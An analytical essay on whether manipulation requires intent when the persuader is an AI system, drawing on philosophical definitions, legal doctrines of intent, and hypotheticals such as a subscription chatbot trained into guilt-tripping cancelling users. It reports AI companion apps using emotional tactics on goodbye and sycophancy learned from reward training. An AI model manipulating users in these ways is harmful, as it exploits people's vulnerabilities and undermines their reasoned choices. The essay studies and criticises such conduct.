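# Whether manipulation requires intent when the persuader is an AI system

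## Why intention-based definitions of manipulation have trouble with AI

Most people recognise manipulation in ordinary life, but philosophers find it hard to define. Roughly, it is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that is neither coercion nor honest reasoning with them. Philosophers disagree about what else the definition should include. Many writers add an intent requirement, under which nobody manipulates another person without meaning to do something to them. This requirement caused only moderate trouble while the influence came from people. Chatbots and recommendation algorithms now influence people too, sometimes in ways that would count as manipulative in a person, and it is often unclear whether anyone or anything intended that influence.

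Suppose a woman wants to leave her choir and the choirmaster wants her to stay. If he tells her that the spring programme includes the solo she has been hoping for, he is using rational persuasion, because he gives her a reason she can check and weigh against her reasons for leaving. If he threatens to tell her employer something she told him in confidence, he is coercing her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as constraining a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. But he might instead tell her that the other altos will be heartbroken, though he knows they have barely noticed her, and hope that she stays out of guilt. She can still leave, and he has given her no good reason to stay. Most people would call this manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March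 2026), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement.

However, some influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is not manipulation. Noggle gives two examples that few would call manipulative. Someone who dresses up for a job interview influences the interviewer without offering much of a reason, and a graphic picture of the dangers of smoking can work on a smoker who learns nothing new from it. AI researchers face the same difficulty and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A definition therefore has to specify which kinds of influence between persuasion and coercion are manipulative, and intention is one criterion theorists have used.

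### Where the definitions put the intention

Susser and colleagues explicitly require intent, defining manipulation of someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in the way they decide. Two more definitions, both from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also require it. In 1996, Noggle described manipulation as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" to break the norms that apply to them, for instance that a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. This implies intent because nobody attempts something by accident. Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition includes the requirement twice. The manipulator is "intentionally interfering" with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, and does so "in order to induce them to fall short".

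These definitions require different intentions. Under the first, the manipulator must be trying to keep the influence hidden, so a guilt trip that the choirmaster makes no effort to disguise would not count as manipulation. Noggle's definition requires the manipulator to be trying to make the woman go wrong. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, reads this as going wrong by the manipulator's own standards, so the choirmaster would have to think the guilt unwarranted. To apply that test to a chatbot, one would need to know what the chatbot considers true or fitting, as well as what it is trying to achieve.

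Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, sort such conditions into two levels. A specific requirement asks for an intention with a particular content, such as Noggle's. A general requirement asks only that the manipulator be an agent, something able to form intentions and act on them. The general requirement alone causes most of the difficulty with AI. If a system cannot intend anything, there is no point in asking what it intended, and it is at most a tool that somebody uses. Susser and colleagues drop the word "intentionally" from their definition of online manipulation, but the definition still treats the technology as a tool with a user, because it refers to "the use of information technology" to influence someone covertly.

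Some research on AI influence also uses the language of intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing a person's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, counted manipulative cues in a model's messages and measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Neither measurement can establish that the model acted deliberately, so the experiments don't test that part of the definition, though they may detect harm just as well without it.

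Dropping intention from the definition of manipulation would remove something that often marks a real difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a packed subway train where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. His intention distinguishes his bump from the others. Similarly, shops, menus and conversations all influence people's choices a little without giving them reasons, but usually no one has an ulterior motive. A definition that ignores intentions needs some other way to exclude these cases.

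### The argument and the replies to it

The people behind an AI system are sometimes the real manipulators, but their intentions cannot account for every case. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and co-authors, describes a hypothetical engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos of interest to users, and measures interest by the time they spend watching. After some training, the algorithm shows them extremist propaganda, which holds the attention of both sympathisers and people it repels. The engineer did not foresee this. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a chapter by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt concludes more generally that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from the whole arrangement, somewhat like collective action, and cannot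 be traced to any individual's intentions.

The difficulty can be put as a short argument:

1. Nothing counts as manipulation unless the manipulator has a certain intention.
2. This system has no intentions.
3. So this system did not manipulate anyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Even if the conclusion is true and the system did not manipulate anyone, the people who built or ran it may have. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five possible answers, which relate to the argument as follows.

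| Answer | What it does to the argument |
|---|---|
| Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind | Rejects premise 1 |
| Manipulation requires intent, so influence of this kind is not manipulation | Accepts both premises and the conclusion |
| Manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technology can manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence | Accepts the argument for the full sense of the word, and drops premise 1 for the looser one |
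| Manipulation is influence without concern for how the influence operates, and a system manipulates if its operation displays no such concern | Rejects premise 1 and puts a lack of concern where the intention was |
| A system is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it | Weakens premise 1 and looks for the state of mind in the designer, so that premise 2 no longer decides the matter |

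Noggle expects many readers to find the first two answers unappealing, for understandable reasons. The first, if left unqualified, brings back the problem of the crowded train. The second implies that a guilt trip is manipulation when a call-centre worker delivers it but not when software produces the same words, even if the customer reacts the same way.

The third answer is less settled than the list suggests. Noggle cites Pepp and co-authors for it, but in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* they deny that talk of manipulative machines is loose or metaphorical. They defend a definition that doesn't require intentions but includes a condition about why the behaviour occurs, which puts them closer to the first answer.

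The fourth comes from Klenk. *Rethinking Manipulation* describes manipulation as "striving for effective influence" combined with indifference to whether the influence reveals reasons to the person. This removes the intention to mislead, but striving is still something like having an aim, which raises the question of whether a machine strives. The weaker mental requirements that Marcia Baron and Kate Manne have proposed for manipulation between people, such as recklessness, raise similar questions.

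None of the listed answers disputes premise 2, and the entry assumes that an algorithm lacks the kind of intent a human might have. Someone could challenge this by defining intent through behaviour, so that a system has functional intent if it would change what it does in the right ways when circumstances changed, whether or not it is conscious. Experiments could then test premise 2. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming in AI models, gives a reason for caution. To deceive, a model must mislead someone while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts, and experimenters who cannot establish the second condition should be wary of calling its behaviour deception. But the claim that a system lacks intent also needs evidence, and pointing out that it is only a program provides very little.

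### How training produces replies that nobody wrote

Every test of intent for a chatbot depends partly on how the chatbot came to behave as it does. The chatbot is built on a language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. The program takes in some text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. To produce a reply, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

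Developers set the numbers in two broad stages, starting with imitation. They run the model over an enormous body of human writing and have it predict each next piece of text from what precedes it. After each prediction, they adjust the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The model picks up patterns of consoling, bargaining and arguing because they help it predict the text, without anyone writing down rules for them. People also wheedle and lay on guilt in writing, so the model can pick up those patterns too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies this as one way AI systems may learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it.

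In the second stage, developers have the model generate replies and use some procedure to score each one. The score may come from human raters, from another program that predicts what raters would prefer, or from a measurable outcome such as whether a customer made a purchase. An algorithm then adjusts the model's settings to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call the score a reward, but it is only a number, and the model need not enjoy it or even represent it. The score also doesn't show why a reply did well. If it is based on purchases, a reply that helped the customer think gets the same score as one that made thinking harder, provided both led to the same purchase.

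Training a system to maximize a score can produce behavior that surprises the people who chose the score. A known example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their opinions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) attributes sycophancy to training on consumers' preferences. Developers who reward the answers that users like can therefore get flattery without asking for it.

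### The cancellation chatbot

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a firm sells a subscription and has a chatbot reply to customers who want to cancel. In the reward stage of training, the developers give each conversation one point if the subscriber stays and none if the subscriber leaves. Of 1,000 users who ask to cancel and receive a plain reply, 100 stay. Of another 1,000 who receive a reply about how hurt the chatbot will be if they leave, 160 stay. The two groups are otherwise alike, so the wording accounts for the difference of 60. Nobody at the firm wrote or asked for the second reply.

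It is not mysterious where the reply came from. Imitation had made pleas of this sort available to the model, and it produced one now and then. Let *p* be the share of cancelling users who get the hurt reply, with the rest getting the plain one. The average score per conversation is then

0.16*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.10 + 0.06*p*,

which grows as *p* grows. An algorithm that changes the settings in whatever direction raises the average score will therefore tend to make the hurt reply more common. It needs no information about guilt or about the subscribers' reasons for leaving, since the two rates of staying are enough. Training does not always find the reply with the highest score, but in this example it found the better-scoring of the two.

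Real products behave in comparable ways. De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 farewells to the six most-downloaded AI companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In 37 per cent of cases the app answered with one of six emotional tactics, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the user's side of these conversations, so the figure describes how the apps respond to a goodbye, not how often human users meet the tactics. In controlled chats with American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by a factor of up to 14. The researchers point out that the firms earn more when users stay longer, and suspect that the firms may build the tactics in. They may be right, but an outside audit records only an app's output, so it cannot always distinguish a line that a designer wrote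 on purpose from one that training favoured because it kept people talking.

In the invented case, the origin of the reply is known, but what the developers know also matters. For two months, they don't know that the chatbot uses the reply. In the third month, they see it in a report and leave it in place.

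## How much intent manipulation between people requires

Whether the cancellation chatbot meets an intent requirement depends on how demanding the requirement is, and philosophers disagree about that even for manipulation between people. The choirmaster who tells a departing alto that the other singers will be heartbroken could say this in at least five states of mind, listed here in descending order of intent.

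| State of mind | The choirmaster |
|---|---|
| Intending to manipulate, under that description | He thinks of what he is doing as manipulating her |
| Intending that the target go wrong | He wants her to feel guilt that he considers unwarranted |
| Intending only that the target do something, with recklessness about the means | He wants her to stay and says whatever might work, without asking himself whether the guilt is warranted |
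| An unconscious motive | He believes he is passing on news, though he only ever passes on such news to people who are leaving |
| No aim at all | He is making conversation and doesn't know that she means to leave |

The order is rough because it mixes what a person intends with whether he is aware of intending it. A motive to make somebody go wrong can be unconscious.

Few philosophers require the manipulator to think of his act as manipulation. Of the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's from 1992 perhaps comes closest to requiring this. Their manipulator puts calculated pressure on what he presumes to be the "manipulable features" of the other person's motivation. Noggle's 1996 definition and Renzo's both require the manipulator to intend that the target go wrong. So does Claudia Mills's, since her manipulator knows that the reasons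 he offers are bad. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, develops Noggle's account but relaxes it to include what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. This is close to Marcia Baron's view, which requires only an aim and recklessness. Kate Manne allows the manipulator's motives to be unconscious. Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, which doesn't mention intention, describes influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, usually against that person's interests. Allen Wood allows for manipulation without a manipulator.

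### Wanting a result without caring how

Shakespeare's Iago clearly intends to lead Othello astray, because he wants him to believe something false. This intention is harder to find in manipulators who use pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a bad cook named Mark who tells his wife to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. Klenk considers this a paradigm of manipulation, yet Mark only wants his wife to eat and isn't trying to give her a false belief or an emotion that he thinks is out of place.

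In Klenk's example of a school cafeteria, a manager puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, because he wants them to eat more of it. Suppose a second manager arranges the food in the same way but also hopes that the pupils will choose for poor reasons. Klenk thinks the two managers are equally manipulative, or equally innocent. If he is right, the second manager's extra intention does not affect how manipulative he is.

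Baron's requirement fits these cases. Her 2014 chapter borrows the criminal-law term *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that a crime involves, and argues that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. The manipulator intends to get the other person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. Baron had earlier described manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much, the opposite of failing to try to stop a drunk friend from driving home. A person can steer others too much without any wish to deceive them. The choirmaster may want to keep his alto, try whatever has kept people before, and never ask himself whether her guilt is warranted. Under a definition that requires him to think her guilt unwarranted, he would not be manipulating her.

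Defenders of the stricter requirement can reply that this choirmaster is pushy or careless, and that carelessness is a different fault from manipulation. This is consistent, but it excludes many people who nag or who press a friend to smoke, because they often care only about the result. A definition of manipulation is supposed to cover those tactics. Noggle's later answer, in his 2025 book, excludes less. It adds another kind of mistake that manipulation can work through, the akratic choice, which a person makes against her own better judgement. Nagging then counts as manipulation when it wears someone down until she does what she thinks unwise. Noggle's encyclopedia entry leaves open whether pressure works this way. Even if it does, someone who nags need not be aiming at that mistake, and would be just as pleased if the other person changed her mind.

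Baron's condition also cannot be a complete definition. A robber meets it, since he wants a result and cares too little about the means, but he is coercing his victim, not manipulating him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about Baron's account of the vice, using the example of someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop. He is overdoing his influence, but few would call it manipulation. Intent and recklessness describe the manipulator's state of mind, and a definition must also cover the kind of influence he uses. Klenk's own proposal, that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person, is meant to cover both.

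### Motives people do not know they have

Baron also argues that manipulators need not be aware of their intention. Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives when she thinks they give her too little attention. In Manne's story, it is plausible both that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this. In another of Manne's cases, Neal manipulates while trying not to. Manne concludes that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to". The choirmaster would be like Neal if he resolved not to pressure the alto and then sighed whenever she mentioned leaving.

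One might object that Joan doesn't manipulate anybody, and is just a lonely and generous woman whose presents have an unfortunate effect. This is probably right if she would have given the same presents even if they caused no guilt. But if her presents get bigger when her relatives call less often, and she would lose interest in giving them if the relatives were grateful but felt no guilt, then the prospect of guilt helps to explain why she gives, and "unfortunate effect" is a poor description. Her conscious thoughts could be the same in either case, so they cannot settle the question.

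Joan is therefore a counterexample only to the demand for conscious intention, since anyone who believes in unconscious intentions can call her a manipulator and keep the intent requirement. Neal is a harder case because he has a conscious intention that conflicts with his supposed motive, and one might say only that he failed to restrain himself. But Manne writes about behaving manipulatively, which describes a manner, and people can speak condescendingly without meaning to condescend. It may also help to consider the target separately. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and defines the latter as behaviour that an injustice explains. If an injustice explains the relatives' guilty visits, then Joan's relatives are manipulated, whether or not Joan is manipulative.

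Young children are a problem for demanding intent requirements. A three-year-old who has learned that tears bring biscuits may cry on purpose, but she has little idea which emotions a situation warrants, so she can hardly intend her father to feel unwarranted pity. Adults still call such behaviour manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it counterintuitive to hold that children are incapable of manipulation. Her age may excuse her from blame, but that doesn't settle whether she manipulated him. Baron's description fits her better, since she wants something and doesn't consider how she gets it, although "reckless" is an odd word for someone who hasn't yet learned to take care.

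Clinicians disagree about whether some habitual behaviour should count as manipulation. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, regards manipulative behaviour as integral to how some patients with personality disorders deal with other people. According to *Mental manipulation*, an online encyclopedia article, the psychologist Marsha Linehan thinks observers are often mistaken when they call people with borderline personality disorder manipulative. The behaviour may be an unthinking expression of intense pain, and not deliberate enough to count as manipulation. Linehan's objection is a practical reason to require some intent. Without that requirement, a patient whose distress keeps the nurses at her bedside could be called manipulative, just like someone who schemes to keep them there.

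It is hard to choose between the requirements by looking at such cases, because people judge them differently. Barnhill reports that usage is inconsistent on whether the manipulator must himself regard the belief or emotion he induces as faulty, or whether it only has to be faulty. If it only has to be faulty, the alto's guilt qualifies when it is in fact unwarranted, whatever the choirmaster thinks of it, so people who disagree about this also disagree about intent. Surveys may not help much. Jongepier and Klenk question how far laypeople's intuitions can reveal the nature of manipulation, especially if it turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp.

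### What intent explains

The best case for an intent requirement is that intent explains several things about manipulation, beginning with why it wrongs the person manipulated. This case relies less on judgments about examples.

In *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, Renzo starts from how autonomous people should ideally make and carry out their decisions, and treats manipulation as a distinctive interference with that process. In later work he adds that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons rather than disabling it. The choirmaster's remark works only if the alto thinks about the other singers and cares how they feel, so his plan depends on her own deliberation. Renzo connects this with Kant's prohibition on treating people merely as means, since the manipulator uses the capacity that makes someone an agent for his own ends. He thinks the same holds when the manipulator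 means well. Someone who manipulates a friend into staying away from an abusive partner is pursuing her good, but he is still imposing his end on her and not leaving her free to choose. If this is what makes manipulation wrong, something with no ends of its own cannot commit that wrong.

An explanation of why intended manipulation is wrong doesn't show that unintended manipulation is impossible. Killing is worse when it is intended, but people still kill by accident. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two reasons for thinking manipulation is wrong: the Kantian reason that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and the welfarist reason that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake. A subscriber who stays because of a machine's plea could make the welfarist complaint whether or not the machine has ends.

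Intent may also explain why it makes sense to resent manipulation. In *Drawing Moral Lines* (2024), a draft from a book in progress, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace follows P. F. Strawson in treating resentment as part of how people hold one another accountable. The alto can reasonably resent the choirmaster when she learns that the other singers barely noticed her, but it would make little sense to resent a misprint in the rehearsal schedule. Jongepier and Klenk similarly observe that people manipulated online tend to feel confused, powerless or tired, rather than angry as they would be with a human manipulator. They did not measure this, however, and the confusion may only mean that people can't tell whom to be angry with.

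Finally, intent distinguishes manipulation from accidental influence. In his 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by agreeing to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door. If they had merely happened to look up whenever he moved that way, the same conditioning would have put him in the hallway, but nobody would have manipulated him. Intent also affects how we judge the person being influenced. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw studied cases in which someone acts immorally under a constraint that a third party created. The third party's intentions changed participants' moral judgements of the person who acted, an effect Phillips and Shaw trace to how participants reasoned about causes.

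Dunstan gives the example of a handsome man walking down the street, who affects the people who see him without aiming to. It would be absurd to call him a manipulator. The chatbot's hurt reply wasn't planned either, but it was no coincidence that it became common, because it kept subscribers.

### Influence that only resembles manipulation

If manipulation requires more intent than machines can have, their influence on people needs another name. Nyholm (2022), in *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, proposes that technologies can relate to people in "manipulation-like" ways. In his comparison with emotion, a social robot can have the facial expressions and behaviour that go with affection but not the inner experience, and it can likewise do some of what manipulators do without fully being one.

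Nyholm has another reason, besides their missing intentions, for thinking that machines don't manipulate in the full sense. He adopts Baron's view that manipulativeness is a vice, and he thinks that only moral agents, who can act on moral reasons and be responsible for failing to, are capable of it. He grants machines a simpler kind of agency, since a self-driving car gets from one place to another in a goal-directed way. A machine could therefore have goals, and perhaps intentions of some sort, without manipulating in the full sense.

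Nyholm adds that people and machines can manipulate as a team. Even a military robot that operates alone for a while serves people's goals and depends on those people to design, monitor and update it and to decide whether to keep using it. He suggests that we can see a company and its recommender system the same way. This avoids the odd result that a firm's influence stops being manipulation once software carries out most of it.

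A three-year-old isn't a responsible moral agent either, so on this view her tears are also only manipulation-like. One could accept this, but then the label no longer separates machines from people. It is also unclear how similar influence must be to human manipulation to deserve the label. Nyholm speaks of overlap with key aspects of human manipulation, but those aspects still need to be specified. The idea of human-machine teams raises a further question about the cancellation chatbot, because for two months nobody at the firm knows about the hurt reply. The firm does want subscribers to stay, which may be enough if the team needs only a shared goal, but not if some human member must intend the tactic or at least know of it.

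Calling the chatbot's plea only manipulation-like also creates a practical problem, because a subscriber may then have no complaint under a rule that forbids manipulation. Another concept might cover her complaint instead. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which one cannot identify in many cases where algorithms select the posts and advertisements people see. Graff concludes that these cases need a different account of what is wrong with the influence. That would keep the meaning of "manipulation" unchanged but would require justifying a new complaint.

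### Intention as one feature among several

Nyholm and Graff both treat some state or capacity of the manipulator as a condition of manipulation proper. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation has strict conditions at all. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes manipulation as pervasive but poorly understood, and prepares the ground for a new theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that theory, manipulation is a cluster concept, which means that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples more or less closely. What they resemble each other in is "mechanification", Cohen's metaphor for operating a person as if she were a mechanism. The metaphor is more apt the more of these features an influence has:

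- an intention to influence the person in a mechanifying way
- working by getting into the person's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects that the person doesn't want
- a departure from what one would expect in the situation.

Intention is on the list but isn't necessary, and the hurt reply has several of the other features. It works on the subscriber's guilt, which is a vulnerability, and few people expect a subscription service to be hurt when they cancel. It also leaves out that the chatbot may have no feelings to hurt. It is less clear whether the effects are unwanted, since some subscribers who stayed because of the plea may be glad they did.

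The cluster view handles Joan and the crying child well, because it can count them as less clear examples of manipulation. It is less useful to someone who has to reach a verdict. The theory draws no sharp boundary, so two people could agree about every feature on the list and still disagree about whether the chatbot manipulates. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts much of the tact that makes social life easier as manipulation. On his view, showing that the chatbot manipulates people would not by itself be much of a criticism.

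### What the chatbot could satisfy in principle

The facts about the cancellation chatbot so far show only that the hurt reply influences people. If influence can be manipulation without an aim behind it, we can judge whether the reply is manipulative without knowing anything about the chatbot's states of mind. Each of the stronger requirements is met only if the chatbot has at least something that functions as an aim, and whether language models have this is partly a question for experiments.

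An unconscious motive may be easier for a machine to have than one would expect. Joan is a manipulator even though she is unaware of wanting her relatives to feel guilty, so manipulation does not require awareness of the motive. If the chatbot produced its plea because the plea keeps subscribers, and would switch to something else that kept more of them, it might have as much of a motive as Joan's case requires. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can have unconscious motives will disagree.

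To meet Baron's combination of intent and recklessness, the chatbot would have to aim to keep the subscriber and care too little about how it does so. Recklessness also seems to require that one could have taken more care, since a thermostat has no concern for anyone and nobody would call it reckless. A chatbot that can recognise a guilt trip and adjust its replies accordingly is a better candidate for recklessness.

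To intend that the subscriber go wrong, the chatbot would have to represent her reasons for leaving and aim at her failing to act on them, which is more demanding. A capable language model might do this, but the training score gives no particular reason to expect it, because the score depends only on whether she stays. To intend its reply as manipulation, the chatbot would also have to classify the reply as manipulation and choose it as such. A system that can use the concept could in principle do this. If Nyholm is right, though, the chatbot could do all of this and still not be responsible for it, leaving the people at the firm as the candidates for responsibility.

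## Looking for the intent in developers and deployers

Someone who writes a letter to make a friend feel guilty manipulates the friend, even though the letter itself has no intentions. The simplest reply to the argument about AI is that a chatbot is like the letter. On this view, the system intends nothing, and any manipulator is among the people who built it, run it or give it instructions. The intent requirement can then stay the same as it is for manipulation between people.

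Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, compares an AI system that a person uses directly to the hammer in a murder, where the intention belongs to the person swinging it. Courts have tended to take a similar view, and Krook cites rulings from Europe, Britain and the United States that refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor. The British ruling described the system as a "highly sophisticated tool".

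A hammer lands roughly where the murderer aims it, but a chatbot produces sentences that nobody at the firm wrote or read beforehand. So one has to connect a person's intention to the influence in question, not just find someone who had an intention.

### Routes from the system to a person

According to Krook, manipulation involves an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and some way for the manipulator to deny it. The intention and incentive can come from the designer, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects of the system.

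Firms sometimes state their purpose. The app-store description for Replika, a companion chatbot, promised "an actual emotional connection" with an AI that almost seems human. Krook infers that if the designers worked with this statement in mind, they directly intended users to befriend the program. That seems right, but befriending isn't manipulation. No firm advertises guilt trips, and a stated purpose usually describes the result a firm wants without the means of achieving it.

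The design of the product may reveal more. A company whose recommendation system makes money from attention has an incentive to keep people on the platform. But an incentive is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, since a gym profits from members who forget to cancel whether or not it arranged for them to forget. Even a company that does aim to engage people doesn't necessarily intend everything its system does. Krook discusses a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The company wanted an engaging product, and a user's death did not serve that aim.

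Krook uses the concept of indirect intention to account for effects that nobody was aiming at, drawing on Jeremy Bentham through Hal Ashton's work on definitions of intent for algorithms. In Bentham's example, a hunter shoots at a deer knowing that he is also likely to hit King William II. He directly intends to kill the deer and indirectly intends to kill the king. Similarly, Replika's designers might have directly intended to give users an artificial friend and indirectly intended the app to hold their attention for long periods.

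The user's aim matters when the user and the target are different people. A man who has a chatbot write messages to make his former partner feel guilty is a manipulator under any account of manipulation. Krook warns that the system's output often won't reveal what the user intended, so investigators may need evidence from outside the conversation. A subscriber trying to cancel through a company's chatbot is both user and target, so her aims can't make the reply manipulative. In her case the relevant user is the deployer, the firm that makes her go through the chatbot to cancel.

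The last route to finding intent requires only that the effect was foreseeable. A designer who wants to show people interesting posts may never consider that some users will become isolated, even though a careful person would have. Krook reads the EU's AI Act as treating such outcomes as intended, and calls the reasoning circular.

| Route | What has to be true of somebody | Evidence that bears on it |
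|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | They wanted the effect and declared it | Advertising, app-store descriptions, presentations to investors |
| Product design | They chose a feature because of its effect | Design documents, the definition of the training score, the deployer's instructions to the system |
| Indirect intention | They wanted something else and knew this effect would probably come with it | Experiment logs, risk assessments, the dates on which reports reached people who could act |
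| User's aim | They used the system to influence another person in this way | Prompts, messages, conduct outside the conversation |
| Foreseeable effect | They should have expected it, whether or not they did | Published research, earlier complaints, tests the firm could have run |

Dates matter a great deal for indirect intention, because a report that arrived in June is no evidence of what anyone intended in March. Foreseeability doesn't depend on what anyone had in mind, so it is a substitute for intention rather than a way to find it.

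### When software picks the winner

Websites raised a simpler version of this problem before chatbots did. In an A/B test, a firm shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and compares how many people in each group buy. Software can run the whole test, assembling the versions and then showing everyone the one that sells best.

Suppose a designer at a travel company gives such software six headlines, five pictures, four button arrangements and a countdown timer that can be on or off, which makes 240 possible pages. She designed the timer for real sales that end at midnight. She wants a clear, attractive page, but she has the software rank pages by purchases. The winning page puts the timer next to an ordinary price and restarts it whenever it runs out. Of every 1,000 visitors, 39 buy, compared with 30 for the same page without the timer. The designer sees a chart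 showing that sales have gone up, but never opens the page.

The page hurries people with a deadline that doesn't exist, which most of us would call manipulative if a salesman did it. But the designer didn't intend the false deadline, because what people intend depends on how they think of it, and she never thought of a false deadline at all. She intended to use whichever page sold best, and this one did. Similarly, an employer may intend to hire the best-qualified applicant, who happens to be a thief, without intending to hire a thief.

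Bentham's hunter doesn't settle the matter either, because he knows about the king, while the designer is more like someone shooting into a wood without looking. If a pressure tactic had done best in each of her last five tests, she would be much more like the hunter.

Suppose the company runs 50 independent tests a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of ending with an exploitative page. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. So the managers can be fairly sure that some page will exploit visitors, even though each designer can reasonably think that hers won't. American tort law treats people who know that a result is "substantially certain" as if they had desired it, according to a passage quoted in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024). Applying this to the managers would be a stretch, because a company digging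 a long tunnel can be nearly sure that somebody will get hurt, and we don't usually conclude that it intends the injury. But the tunnel company normally takes precautions, and the travel company could have had someone look at the winning pages.

Automated testing also provides the deniability in Krook's definition without anyone having to arrange it. A cynical designer who wanted a false deadline, but didn't want to be caught asking for one, could run the same test with the same software as the innocent designer and get the same winning page. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether they ruled out any versions beforehand, whether they looked at the winner, and what they did when they saw it. An experiment log may record some of this. If it shows that someone compared the two pages and kept the timer to gain nine more sales per thousand, that person kept the timer deliberately.

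### From intention to carelessness

One response to the case of the innocent designer is to require only negligence, not intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the view that a system is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from being so. The innocent designer meets that standard because she released the software to paying customers and never checked what it selected.

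This closes a loophole. If only intention counts, a firm does best by knowing as little as possible about its product, and it can reduce its responsibility by replacing salespeople, who have intentions, with software. Ayres and Balkin object to the same loophole in law, arguing that people should not get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

But suppose two firms' chatbots send the same guilt-inducing reply, with the same effect on customers. One firm did no testing, while the other tested thoroughly but was unlucky. If manipulativeness depends on the designer's care, as this view holds, only the first firm's chatbot is manipulative, which is hard to believe when the replies are identical. It would be more natural to say that both chatbots are manipulative but only one firm is to blame.

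Defining manipulation by the designer's carelessness is also circular. A designer who took too little care to prevent spelling mistakes has not made a manipulative system, so the definition must mean too little care to prevent *manipulation*. To apply it, we already need to know which influences count as manipulation, and we can't learn that from the designer's carelessness.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) uses the distinction between recklessness and negligence in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Reckless people knowingly take a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while negligent people should have been aware of the risk but weren't. A reckless designer knows that tests like hers tend to favour tricks, but runs one without checks because she wants the sales. She has an aim and consciously accepts doubtful means to it. That is close to what Marcia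 Baron thinks is enough for manipulation between people, so there is a good case for calling this designer a manipulator who works through software. A negligent designer has no attitude towards the means, because they never crossed her mind. She is at fault, but calling her a manipulator seems wrong, just as it would be wrong to accuse an inattentive driver of assault.

Some designers fall between the two. A designer may avoid looking at the winning page because she suspects what she would find. Gervais and Nay point out that courts can treat such wilful blindness as knowledge, and that it becomes harder to excuse when tests are available. Ordinary moral judgment seems to agree, since people who take care not to find something out usually suspect it already.

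### Intent that courts infer and intent that they assign

Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never treated intent as simply a report of someone's state of mind. In contract law, they cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Criminal courts usually infer intent from circumstances. They also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay conclude that the useful question about AI is when the law should treat its conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether a product was defective. Responsibility stays with the people and firms behind the AI.

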